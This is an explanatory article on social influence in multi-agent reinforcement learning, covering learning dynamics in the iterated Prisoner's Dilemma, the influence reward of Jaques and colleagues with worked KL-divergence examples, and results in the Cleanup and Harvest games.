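# Social influence in multi-agent reinforcement learning

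## Learning agents, mixed motives and the ways one agent affects another

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program, usually a neural network, that observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Its behaviour also affects what the others do next and what they learn, and the term *social influence* covers both effects. Researchers study social influence because selfish learners often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off, and influence may help prevent this. Designers can reward agents for affecting one another, let them reward or penalise each other, or build agents that choose actions based on what the others will learn from them.

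### One learning agent

The basic concepts fit into a game with two players, A and B, and two moves. In each round both players choose at the same time to cooperate or to defect, and they receive these points (A's first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, or the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma when the same players play it repeatedly. Many papers use other payoffs, so readers need each paper's payoff scale to interpret its numbers.

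Suppose first that B does not learn and flips a fair coin each round. A then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard form of such a problem, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of the next state, and a reward for each action in each state. A's *policy* is the rule that gives its probability of each action in each state. A's *return* is the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, mutual cooperation forever has a return of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and mutual defection forever has a return of 10.

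The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards, minus the value of the state. Suppose A also cooperates half the time. It averages 2.25 points a round, so the value is 22.5. Cooperating this round earns 1.5 points on average, and defecting earns 3. A's choice doesn't affect later rounds, because B's coin does not respond to A. Cooperation therefore has an advantage of −0.75, and defection has an advantage of +0.75.

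*Policy gradient* methods turn advantages into learning. The policy depends on adjustable numbers θ (the weights of the network), and the method moves them a small step in the direction that raises the expected return J fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ Adv(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s, Adv(s, a) is the advantage, and E is the average over the states and actions the agent encounters. Each step makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A will cooperate less and less, which is the best it can do against a coin. In practice, the agent estimates the advantages from experience. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used an actor-critic method, in which one output of the network gives the policy (the actor) and another estimates the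 value (the critic). Subtracting the estimated value from the return makes the gradient estimates less noisy.

### Several learning agents

The standard model for more than one learner is the *Markov game*. The agents share one state, but each has its own actions and its own reward, and the next state and all the rewards depend on all the agents' actions. Often each agent observes only part of the state. The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game if the state is the pair of moves from the last round.

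In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) classify games by how closely the players' interests align. Interests coincide entirely in some games and conflict entirely in others, such as Go. *Mixed-motive games* lie between these extremes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players prefer cooperating for 3 points each to defecting for 1 point each, but each would most like to defect while the other cooperates. The game is also a *social dilemma*, because each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate.

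If B also learns, A's environment keeps changing, because B's policy is part of it. When B cooperated half the time, A's two moves were worth 1.5 and 3 points. Once B cooperates only one time in ten, they are worth 0.3 and 1.4, so A's earlier estimates are out of date. This is called *non-stationarity*, and Du and colleagues describe it as an improvement in one agent's policy changing the distribution of the other agents' experience. The best-known guarantees for single-agent learning assume a fixed environment, so they no longer apply.

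The easy response is to ignore the problem. A *naive learner* improves its own return while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write its update as

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∇_θ¹ V¹(θ¹, θ²)

where V¹ is agent 1's expected return, θ¹ and θ² are the two agents' policy parameters, and δ is the step size. The gradient runs over θ¹ only. That θ² is about to change too, partly because of what agent 1 does, appears nowhere in the formula.

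### Why two naive learners usually defect

Let A cooperate with probability p and B with probability q, both ignoring the past. A's average reward per round is 1 + 4q − p − pq. Its slope in p is −(1 + q), which is negative whatever B does, so A learns to cooperate less and, by symmetry, so does B. At p = q = ½, the slope of A's reward is −1.5 in its own cooperation and +3.5 in B's, so if both raised their cooperation together, each would gain at a rate of 2. But a naive learner follows only the slope in its own cooperation, so both stop cooperating and their average reward falls from 2.25 points each to 1 point each.

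A's expected payoffs change when B can remember A's previous move. Suppose B cooperates with probability 0.9 after A has cooperated and 0.2 after A has defected. Constant cooperation then earns A 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points a round, and constant defection earns 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. A selfish learner that gives enough weight to later rounds therefore has a reason to cooperate.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, work out how responsive B has to be for learning to move A towards cooperation. In their version of the game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. They define B's degree of reciprocity, r, as the difference between its two probabilities (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 in the example). Each extra unit of cooperation loses A c and gains it b·r, so A's gradient points towards cooperation if r is above c/b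 and towards defection if r is below it. The payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0 don't fit this form, so the exact threshold doesn't apply to them, but the same reasoning does.

On average, agents with random starting policies do not reciprocate. Foerster and colleagues ran pairs of naive learners that could condition their actions on the previous round. Each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 0 and its partner −3. Over 50 training runs, the average reward was −1.98 a step, which means almost constant mutual defection. The learners used exact gradients, so noisy estimates can't explain the result.

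Selfish learners don't always end up defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish gradient learners, each playing all the others, with c/b = ½. When all had the same learning rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When learning rates varied widely, it ended near generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives some defections. In both cases the agents first stopped forgiving defection. But when learning rates varied, the slow learners still had high reciprocity at that point, and there were enough of them to reverse the others' gradients. This result is for a large population and doesn't show that a single pair of learners would avoid defection.

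The other exceptions concern Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that such an agent, playing a copy of itself and remembering one round, can move from constant defection to a cooperative policy known as Pavlov or win-stay, lose-shift. This policy cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and otherwise defects. The proof assumes suitably optimistic starting estimates and a discount factor greater than the ratio of the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator to the extra payoff from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. With the payoffs above, that ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, and no discount factor below 1 exceeds it,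 so the theorem does not cover A and B.

It does fit an older finding. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes two Q-learners that cooperate by the same win-stay, lose-shift rule when they change their estimates slowly and weigh the future heavily. Each received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one defected, it received 1.2 and the other received −0.2. The ratio there is only 0.2. Learners that discarded past experience or looked only a short way ahead went back to defecting. Cooperation between selfish learners thus seems to depend a lot on how large the temptation to defect is, and the 3, 1, 5, 0 version is a hard case.

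### Cleanup and Harvest

In a matrix game, an agent cooperates by choosing a single action, but in richer environments cooperation is a pattern of behaviour over many steps that the agent has to learn. *Sequential social dilemmas* are games of this kind, and *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes cooperation and defection in them as policies. Hughes and colleagues give conditions for such dilemmas with any number of players. Mutual cooperation must give a player a higher reward than mutual defection, and a higher reward than cooperating while everyone else defects. There must also be a reason to defect: fear (defecting is better when few others cooperate), greed (defecting is better when most others do), or both. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, since defecting yields 1 instead of 0 against a defector and 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator.

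Two such games, Cleanup and Harvest, recur throughout this literature. In Hughes and colleagues' versions, five agents move around a grid, each seeing a 15-by-15-cell window, and an agent receives a reward of +1 for each apple it collects.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and a river some distance away fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a certain level none grow. Each episode starts just above that level, so no agent earns any reward until one leaves the field to clean the river. An agent can't collect apples while it is cleaning, and the apples it makes possible go to whichever agents are in the field.

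Agents in Harvest have to limit how many apples they take, but they have no cleaning to do. An empty spot regrows an apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two cells: 0.05 per step with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. An apple therefore takes about 20 steps to grow back in a dense patch and about 200 when only one apple remains nearby. A patch with no apples left stays empty for the rest of the episode.

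Both games also give every agent a fining beam. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gives the rewards as −1 for firing the beam and −50 for any agent hit. In the earlier description by Hughes and colleagues, a miss carries no penalty. A hit lowers the *collective return*, the sum of all agents' returns from the environment, by 51 points. Punishment therefore raises the collective return only if it prevents a lot of overharvesting.

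Selfish learners do badly in both games. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five playing at a time, on Cleanup and on a variant of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Early in training, the selfish agents fined each other so often that their returns were negative. They learned to stop fining each other but not to cooperate, and ended with a mean collective return of −9.9 in Cleanup and 588 in the Harvest variant. Populations with an added reward for favouring the others reached 564 and 1,553.

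### Two meanings of influence

In the earlier example, B cooperates with probability 0.9 if A cooperated in the last round and 0.2 if A defected. When A switches from defecting to cooperating, B's probability of cooperating next round rises by 0.7, even though B's policy is the same. This is influence on *behaviour*. Over many rounds, A's actions also enter the data from which B computes its gradient, and so change the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 themselves. This is influence on *learning*. Freezing B's parameters separates the two, because it removes only the influence on learning. Jaques and colleagues give an agent an influence reward for affecting other agents' behaviour, while opponent shaping, which Foerster and colleagues introduced to deep reinforcement learning, aims to affect their learning.

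A can influence B's actions without influencing its learning, and the reverse. If B's parameters are frozen, it can respond to every move A makes and learn nothing. If B ignores the past, A's moves have no effect on its next action, but B still learns from A. The slope of B's expected payoff with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −(1 + p), where p is A's probability of cooperating. This slope is −1 if A always defects and −2 if A always cooperates. Unconditional cooperation by A therefore makes B learn to defect faster, so A's influence on B's learning can be strong but in the wrong direction for both players.

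Influence on behaviour and influence on learning are also connected. In Wolfe and Plotkin's analysis, the degree of reciprocity measures how much A's last move changes B's next one, which is influence on behaviour. Whether it exceeds c/b determines which way A's policy moves, which is influence on learning. An agent can therefore change what others learn by changing how it responds to them.

A can reach B by four routes, and they differ in which effect they have. With A and B in Cleanup:

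| Route | B's next action under its present policy | The policy B learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed actions | B sees A head for the field and follows | B comes to follow A more, or less, depending on what it finds there |
| Messages | B receives a symbol from A and changes course | B comes to heed A's symbols or to ignore them |
| Shared state | A cleans, apples appear, and B walks to them | B learns to wait in the field while A cleans |
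| B's rewards | No effect, unless B's policy takes rewards as an input | A fine of 50 makes whatever B had just done less likely in future |

An agent's movements can convey information to other agents. In one Cleanup run that Jaques and colleagues examined, one agent with the influence reward had learned to move only when it was going after an apple. When it set off towards an apple outside another agent's view, its movement showed that an apple was there, and the other agent's action probabilities shifted. Their communication experiments use explicit messages instead. Each agent picks a symbol at every step, and the others receive it as an input on the next step. Listeners do not have to use the symbol, so it influences their behaviour only to the extent that they have learned to respond to it.

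## How the social-influence reward is computed

To reward an agent for influence on behaviour, a designer has to measure how much one agent's action changed what another did next. Jaques and colleagues compare the other agent's action probabilities with their average over all the actions the first agent might have taken. Call the first agent k and the other j. At each step k's reward is

r_k = α · e_k + β · c_k

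where e_k is the reward from the environment (apples and fines, for example), c_k is the influence reward, and α and β are weights. Jaques and colleagues searched for weights that worked well, and in the basic version they raised β linearly over the first 20 to 350 million steps of training.

### From counterfactual actions to a number

In the basic version, j sees k's action before choosing its own, so k's action is one of the inputs to j's policy. The calculation then has four steps:

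1. k acts, and j's network gives j's action probabilities, given k's action a_k and j's own view s_j.
2. The training program replaces k's action in j's input with a *counterfactual action*, one that k could have taken but did not, and runs j's network again with everything else unchanged. It repeats this for several counterfactual actions.
3. It averages j's probabilities over k's possible actions, including the one k took, and weights each by how likely k was to take it. The result is the policy j would have if it could not see what k did.
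4. It measures how far j's actual probabilities lie from this average, and adds up the results for all the other agents.

As a formula,

c_k = Σ_j KL( p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) )

p(a_j | s_j) = Σ_ã p(ã | s_j) · p(a_j | ã, s_j)

where ã runs over k's possible actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

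For each action j might choose, the divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the action's probability after k's actual action and its average probability. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the action's probability after k's actual action. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) also describes the divergence as the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from P with a code designed for Q.

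Suppose k has two actions, a and b, and picks each half the time. Agent j goes left with probability 0.9 after a and 0.1 after b, and otherwise goes right. On average it goes left half the time. The influence of a is therefore

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

and by symmetry b also earns 0.368. In the best Harvest run of the basic version, β was 0.224. At that weight, 0.368 nats add about 0.08 to k's reward. An apple adds 1 if α is 1.

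### Rare actions earn more

Now let k prefer a, while j's policy stays the same:

| k picks a | j's average probability of left | Influence of a | Influence of b | Mean influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.025 | 1.238 | 0.146 |
| 99% of the time | 0.892 | 0.0003 | 1.689 | 0.017 |

j reacts to a and b exactly as before, but the average has moved towards its reaction to a. Common actions therefore earn little and rare ones a lot. An action that k takes with probability p can't earn more than ln(1/p) per influenced agent, because the average already contains j's reaction to that action with weight p. If k always takes the same action, it earns nothing, however strongly j responds. The influence reward thus gives k a reason to keep varying what it does.

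That isn't always desirable. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, B cooperated with probability 0.9 after A had cooperated and 0.2 after A had defected. Suppose A cooperates nine times in ten and receives the influence reward for its effect on B's next move. A then receives about 0.02 nats for each cooperation and 0.95 for each defection. The influence term alone therefore encourages an agent that mostly cooperates to defect more often, though the environment's reward may outweigh this.

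How rare an action is also depends on what the observer can see. The formula weights k's actions by their probability given j's view, which may lack something that k can see. In the Cleanup run described earlier, one agent moved only when it was going after an apple. An agent that couldn't see the apple would not expect the move, even though it was close to certain given the moving agent's own view, so the move could earn a lot of influence.

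The divergence measures only the size of k's effect on j. If j went right after a and left after b, k would earn the same reward, and k can have as much influence on an agent that flees from it as on one that follows it. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, point out that the reward ignores whether the influence benefits either agent. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative, and whether it raises the collective return has to be tested by experiment.

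### Mutual information and empowerment

The mean influence in the last column of the table is the *mutual information* between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. To derive this, weight the influence of each of k's actions by its probability (everything here is for a fixed situation):

Σ p(a_k) · KL( p(a_j | a_k) ‖ p(a_j) )

= Σ Σ p(a_k) · p(a_j | a_k) · ln( p(a_j | a_k) / p(a_j) )

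= Σ Σ p(a_k, a_j) · ln( p(a_k, a_j) / (p(a_k) · p(a_j)) )

The last step uses p(a_k) · p(a_j | a_k) = p(a_k, a_j), and the last line is the definition of mutual information. An agent doesn't need to compute the whole sum, because the average influence of the actions it takes approaches that sum over many steps. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of estimate to train an agent to reveal or hide its goal, measuring the divergence between the agent's policy for its current goal and its policy averaged over all goals.

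Jaques and colleagues rewarded k for the effect of the specific action it took because they expected this to be easier to learn from than a reward equal to the mutual information. With the mutual information as the reward, if k picked a 90% of the time, it would receive 0.146 for either a or b, regardless of which action had the larger effect.

They also caution that whether a policy trained this way ends up approximating the mutual information depends on the learning dynamics. In the simplest case, with one step, a fixed j and no other reward, training increases the mutual information. The derivative of the mutual information with respect to the probability of one of k's actions is that action's influence minus 1. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the constant 1 cancels, and a policy gradient on the influence reward is also a gradient on the mutual information. If k chooses a 90%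 of the time, action b earns more and becomes more common until both earn 0.368. In real training, j is also learning and k is also rewarded for collecting apples, so the mutual information is no longer guaranteed to increase.

The highest mean influence k can achieve over this j is 0.368 nats, which is also k's *empowerment* over j's next action. Empowerment is an older intrinsic reward for single agents. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined it as the information-theoretic capacity of the channel through which an agent acts on the world. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) gives this capacity as the largest mutual information between actions and later observations that can be reached by varying the action probabilities while the effects of each action stay fixed. Empowerment therefore stays at 0.368 nats whatever k does, while k's mean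 influence falls to 0.146 nats when it picks action a 90% of the time.

Jaques and colleagues call their reward a social form of empowerment. The comparison is fair, but their reward measures the influence k exerts under its present policy, while empowerment measures the influence it could exert. The two also usually have different targets. In the work of Shah and colleagues, each agent seeks control over its own future state and treats the others' actions as noise, though an "altruistic" agent can maximise another's empowerment instead.

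Other measures can replace the KL divergence. *Pointwise mutual information* uses only the action j actually took. In the 50% case, k earns ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for action a if j then goes left and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 if j goes right. On average, this reward still equals the mutual information. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint and can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693. This limits the reward for rare actions, so b would earn 0.292 instead of 1.238 in the 90% case, but the average reward is no longer the mutual information.

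Jaques and colleagues report that the choice of measure made little difference. Their best basic runs used the Jensen–Shannon divergence in Cleanup and pointwise mutual information in Harvest, so the identity doesn't strictly apply to the Cleanup run. Later papers such as *MAGIC* (2026) and *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keep the comparison with alternative actions but apply it to effects on the environment's state.

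### Influence and coincidence

Two agents' actions can be correlated without either affecting the other. Suppose that in Cleanup both k and j saw, ten steps ago, whether apples were growing. k now heads for the field if they were and stays put if they weren't. j ignores k and heads for the field with probability 0.9 if apples were growing and 0.1 if they weren't. If apples were growing half the time, the two agents' moves have the same statistics as in the worked example. An estimate based only on those statistics would give k an influence of 0.368 nats, even though k has no effect on j.

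To avoid this, the calculation has to hold fixed everything that j's choice depends on apart from k's action. Fixing j's current view is not enough. The agents have a recurrent network, an LSTM, whose internal state carries information from earlier steps, and j's memory of the apples is in that state. Jaques and colleagues therefore give a more exact formula that includes j's memory state u_j:

c_k = Σ_j KL( p(a_j | a_k, s_j, u_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j, u_j) )

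With the memory fixed, changing k's action in j's input leaves j's probabilities as they were, and the influence is correctly zero.

In causal inference this is a counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in one particular situation if the action had been different. An intervention, by contrast, estimates an action's general effect. Computing a counterfactual often requires inferring hidden factors from what happened. The basic version avoids this because the training program has j's network and all its stored inputs, so it can run the network again.

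A causal diagram shows each variable with arrows to the variables it directly affects. In the basic version, arrows run to j's action from k's action in the same step and from j's view and memory. An arrow back from j's action to k's would create a loop, which isn't allowed, so k has to act first and j can't influence k.

The basic version therefore needs access to j's policy network during training, needs the influencers to act first, and needs the influencers and the influenced agents to be separate groups. With five agents there can be one to four influencers, and the best runs had one in Cleanup and three in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues relax these assumptions in two further versions:

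| | Basic version | Message version | Learned-model version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What k varies | Its action | Its symbol | Its action |
| When j responds | Same step | Next step | Next step |
| Source of j's probabilities | j's own network | j's own network | k's model of j |
| Who can influence whom | Influencers influence the rest | Every agent, every other | Every agent, every other |
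| Influence on agents out of k's view | Counts | Counts | Does not count |

### Influence through messages

The message version rewards agents for the effect of the symbols they send each other. Agents had nine symbols to choose from in the best Cleanup run and seven in the best Harvest run. The influence of k's message is the divergence between j's action probabilities given the symbol k sent and j's probabilities averaged over the symbols k might have sent:

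c_k = Σ_j KL( p(a_j | m_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) )

Here m_k is k's symbol from the previous step. The delay removes the loop in the causal diagram, so all agents can influence each other. But the calculation still requires access to j's network.

Each agent's network has two sets of outputs. One set controls movement and learns only from the environment's reward, e. The other chooses symbols and learns from the combined reward αe + βc, where c is the influence reward. In the best Cleanup run, α was 0, so the symbol outputs learned from the influence reward alone.

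Jaques and colleagues argue that this separation rules out harmful influence. Since only the environment's reward trains j's movements, j will learn to respond to k's symbols only if doing so increases that reward. They add that k gains nothing from sending unreliable symbols when the agents meet repeatedly, because j would learn to ignore them, but that this may not hold for one-off encounters.

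But the argument concerns the listener's reward, which can diverge from the collective return in a social dilemma. In Harvest, a symbol that indicates where the last apples are helps j but could cause the patch to be depleted sooner. During training, j may also keep responding to a symbol that has stopped being useful, because j takes time to learn that it has.

### A learned model of the other agents

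In the remaining version, k learns to predict j's actions, so it no longer needs access to j's network. Jaques and colleagues add a second set of layers, including a separate LSTM, to each agent's network and call it a *model of other agents*. It receives the agents' latest actions and k's own view, and it outputs a probability for each possible next action of every other agent. After each step, supervised learning adjusts the model to make the actions the others actually took more probable. To compute its influence, k feeds the model the action it took and then the alternatives, and compares the predictions.

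The causal diagram is now longer because k's action affects j's next action through the next state of the environment and through what j sees and remembers. The model has to capture all of that, including j's memory, which k can't observe. The current state of the environment affects both k's action and j's next action, so there is again a risk of mistaking coincidence for influence. But apart from chance, k's action depends only on k's own view and memory, and the model receives both as inputs. Comparing k's possible actions with those inputs held fixed therefore isolates the effect of k's action, as long as the model is accurate.

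Jaques and colleagues expect an inaccurate model to produce noisy estimates of influence. The errors also tend to inflate the reward where there is no influence, because the KL divergence is never negative. Suppose j ignores k and goes left half the time, while k takes action b one time in ten. From a few unrepresentative cases, k's model has learned that j goes left 80% of the time after b. Each time k takes b, it then receives a reward of about 0.16 nats, even though b has no effect on j. Such errors are most likely for rare actions, since the model has the fewest examples of them. For an action that k never takes in some situation, the model can only extrapolate.

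The best-performing settings are consistent with the idea that the model's accuracy matters. The best weight on the model's prediction error was 15.0 in Cleanup and 10.9 in Harvest when agents used the model to compute influence, compared with 1.3 and 1.7 for agents that had the same model but no influence reward.

To limit the errors, Jaques and colleagues count influence on j only when j is within k's field of view, where predictions are more accurate. They note that this may encourage agents to stay close together, which they consider reasonable because people also seek company. The rule in effect rewards proximity, since influence is never negative and another agent in view can only add to it. They describe similar behaviour in earlier work on video-game adversaries, where agents that maximised the mutual information between their own actions and the player's next state tended to stay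 near the player. Another drawback, in Cleanup, is that an agent in the apple field gets no influence reward for its effect on an agent at the river that it can't see, even though the number of apples depends on whether someone cleans there.

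## Whether rewarding influence raises the collective return

An agent can earn the influence reward by helping others or by hindering them, so only experiments can show how the reward affects the collective return. Jaques and colleagues found that it raised the return in Cleanup and Harvest. But their scores come from a small number of selected runs, and in later comparisons on other games, agents trained with the reward have often done no better than ordinary selfish learners.

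### Three experiments with five agents

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents, each with its own network, using A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which gathers experience from several copies of the game at once. They compared agents trained with each version of the influence reward against plain A3C agents and against an *ablation*, which had the same inputs and network as the influence agents but no influence reward. In the basic experiment, the ablated agents could see everyone's actions, even those of agents out of view. In the message experiment, they could send symbols but learned which ones to send from the environment's reward alone. In the learned-model experiment, they predicted the other agents' actions.

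The table shows the final collective returns, along with the best earlier scores, which Hughes and colleagues obtained with "inequity-averse" agents. These agents lose reward when their returns differ too much from those of the other agents.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, message version | 166 | 951 |
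| Influence, learned-model version | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat plain A3C in both games. The learned-model version had both the smallest margin, about 20% in Harvest, and the largest, more than 300% in Cleanup. No version beat inequity aversion in both games. The learned-model version beat it in Cleanup but fell 162 points short in Harvest, while the other two beat it in Harvest but fell 85 and 109 points short in Cleanup. Jaques and colleagues point out that their agents had a harder task, because inequity-averse agents need to see one another's rewards, while influence agents need to see only actions.

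The influence reward accounts for only part of the gain over A3C. In the learning curves, agents that merely saw or predicted the others' actions did better than plain A3C, and agents with the influence reward did better still. In the message experiment, the influence agents were ahead of the ablated ones for most of training. Jaques and colleagues seem to overstate the reward's importance when they call it essential for any reasonable learning in Harvest, since plain A3C agents still earned 485 there.

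### What the influencers did

To check that the reward works as intended, Jaques and colleagues built a small environment in which one agent starts out trapped in a box. A second agent can open the box or keep eating apples, which never run out. After training, plain A3C agents opened the box in 0% of runs and influence agents in 88%, usually within the first few steps. In one run they plotted step by step, the influence reward jumped when the box opened.

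The reward can lead an agent to free another without any instruction to help. But the apples never run out, so the freed agent takes nothing from its rescuer, and this is not a social dilemma. The environment also had no action for shutting an agent in, though doing so would have changed that agent's behaviour too.

In the Cleanup run where the influencer moved only to go after an apple, other agents could also tell from its movements when there were no apples. At one point the influencer turned away from the apple field, which it could see but an agent that had been cleaning the river could not. Jaques and colleagues saw similar signalling in Harvest and liken it to the waggle dance of bees. A cleaner with this information can better judge when to leave the river, which might explain part of the higher return. But these examples come from high-scoring runs and don't show how many points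 the signals added.

In the message experiment, the influence agents used their symbols more consistently than the ablated agents, meaning that a given symbol tended to accompany a particular action by the sender. Jaques and colleagues also measured the mutual information between one agent's symbol and another's next action. It was close to zero for the ablated agents. For the influence agents it was high, but only at steps where influence was at least average, which were less than 10% of all steps. This result is partly true by definition. The average influence of a symbol is the mutual information between the symbol and the response, so steps selected for high influence will tend to show a strong link between the two.

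### How reliable the scores are

Each score comes from five training runs with different random seeds, using the best settings that a random search found. If those runs were also used to choose the settings, the score will tend to be too high. With ten equally good settings, for example, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. The search covered the baselines too, but the influence agents had extra settings to tune, such as the weight on influence and the number of influencers. Jaques and colleagues also plotted results for the five best settings of each method, and the influence agents were still ahead. This makes a single lucky setting an unlikely explanation, though the search also picked those five for their high scores.

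The Harvest results exclude every run in which an agent failed to learn to collect apples, as the earlier results of Hughes and colleagues did. Such runs have very high collective returns because four agents deplete the apples more slowly than five, so a high collective return in Harvest is not by itself evidence of restraint. Excluding these runs is reasonable if the aim is to measure cooperation, but it means the scores don't cover all runs.

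In the best settings for the basic version in Cleanup, the influenced agents also received the influence reward, so they earned something for reacting to the influencer whether or not it got them any apples. Jaques and colleagues report that this addition sometimes helps, but it is unclear how much of the score of 190 came from it and how much from rewarding the influencer. Neither the best settings in Harvest nor the other two experiments included this addition, so it can't explain those results.

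### Collective return and equality

If the aim is a high collective return, a more direct approach is to reward agents for it. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents whose reward was

r_k = e_k + η · Σ_{i≠k} e_i

where e_i is agent i's reward from the environment and η is the weight on the other agents' rewards. The best weight was 0.85 in both games, and these agents achieved higher collective returns than selfish ones. But they shared the apples very unequally. In Cleanup, no solution with a collective return above 20 left every agent with a return above zero.

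Under this formula, an agent with η = 0.85 receives 1 for each apple it collects and 0.85 for each apple another agent collects. If its cleaning lets the others collect two more apples, it receives 1.7 and has no reason to go to the field itself. The group can therefore settle into a division of labour in which some agents always clean and never collect apples.

People face the same tension in Cleanup. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes an experiment in which groups that contributed more earned more, but participants who contributed more than their group's average collected fewer apples than their groupmates. Any group that cleans the river will therefore have unequal returns unless its members take turns.

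To take account of inequality, Jaques and colleagues multiplied the collective return by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient of the individual returns:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |e_i − e_j| / (2N · Σ_i e_i)

Here N is the number of agents and e_i is now agent i's total. Suppose three agents collect 100 apples each and two collect none. Then G = 1,200/3,000 = 0.4, and the collective return of 300 counts as 180. Five agents who share 190 apples equally would score higher. On this measure, the influence agents still did better than both plain A3C and the ablated agents in all three experiments.

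How much return to give up for equality is a value judgement, and using the Gini coefficient means accepting one such judgement. The coefficient also measures only what agents receive, not what they contribute or need. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) covers social dilemmas in which the players have different payoffs, where the coefficient would give a group a worse score even if everyone cooperated fully.

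Training on the collective return may have another drawback. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) tested trained agents in unfamiliar social situations and found that training on the collective return often produced less robust policies than training on individual reward. A high score within the training group is therefore not enough to show that an agent will cooperate well with others.

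### Reproductions and later comparisons

Attempts to repeat the experiments have used a different learning algorithm with untuned settings, so they neither confirm nor refute the original scores. In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) combined empowerment with curiosity, another intrinsic reward. Heemskerk trained several kinds of agents in Cleanup and Harvest, with and without intrinsic rewards, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that the intrinsic rewards made a difference, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest, but warned that both findings hold only without tuning. Jaques and colleagues report results from the best settings found in a search, so the two sets of results are compatible.

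The open-source version of the two games has the same gap. Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques wrote the original code, and Heemskerk later extended it. The code can train agents with the learned-model version of the reward, but the documentation in timf34's *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, a copy of the code on GitHub, includes results only for untuned PPO and describes A3C as "untested".

More recent papers use the influence reward as a baseline for their own methods. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested it with four agents in two grid games. In Stag-Hunt, an agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point, or two or more agents can catch a stag together and share 10 points. In Snowdrift, clearing a pile of snow gives every agent 6 points, but those who clear it lose 4 points in total, so each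 agent would rather leave the work to others.

With one stag on the map, the influence agents mostly hunted hares, as plain A3C agents did. With two stags, both kinds of agents learned to hunt stags, but the A3C agents were more stable and earned more. In Snowdrift, both kinds failed to coordinate and fell short of the best possible average of 30 points per agent.

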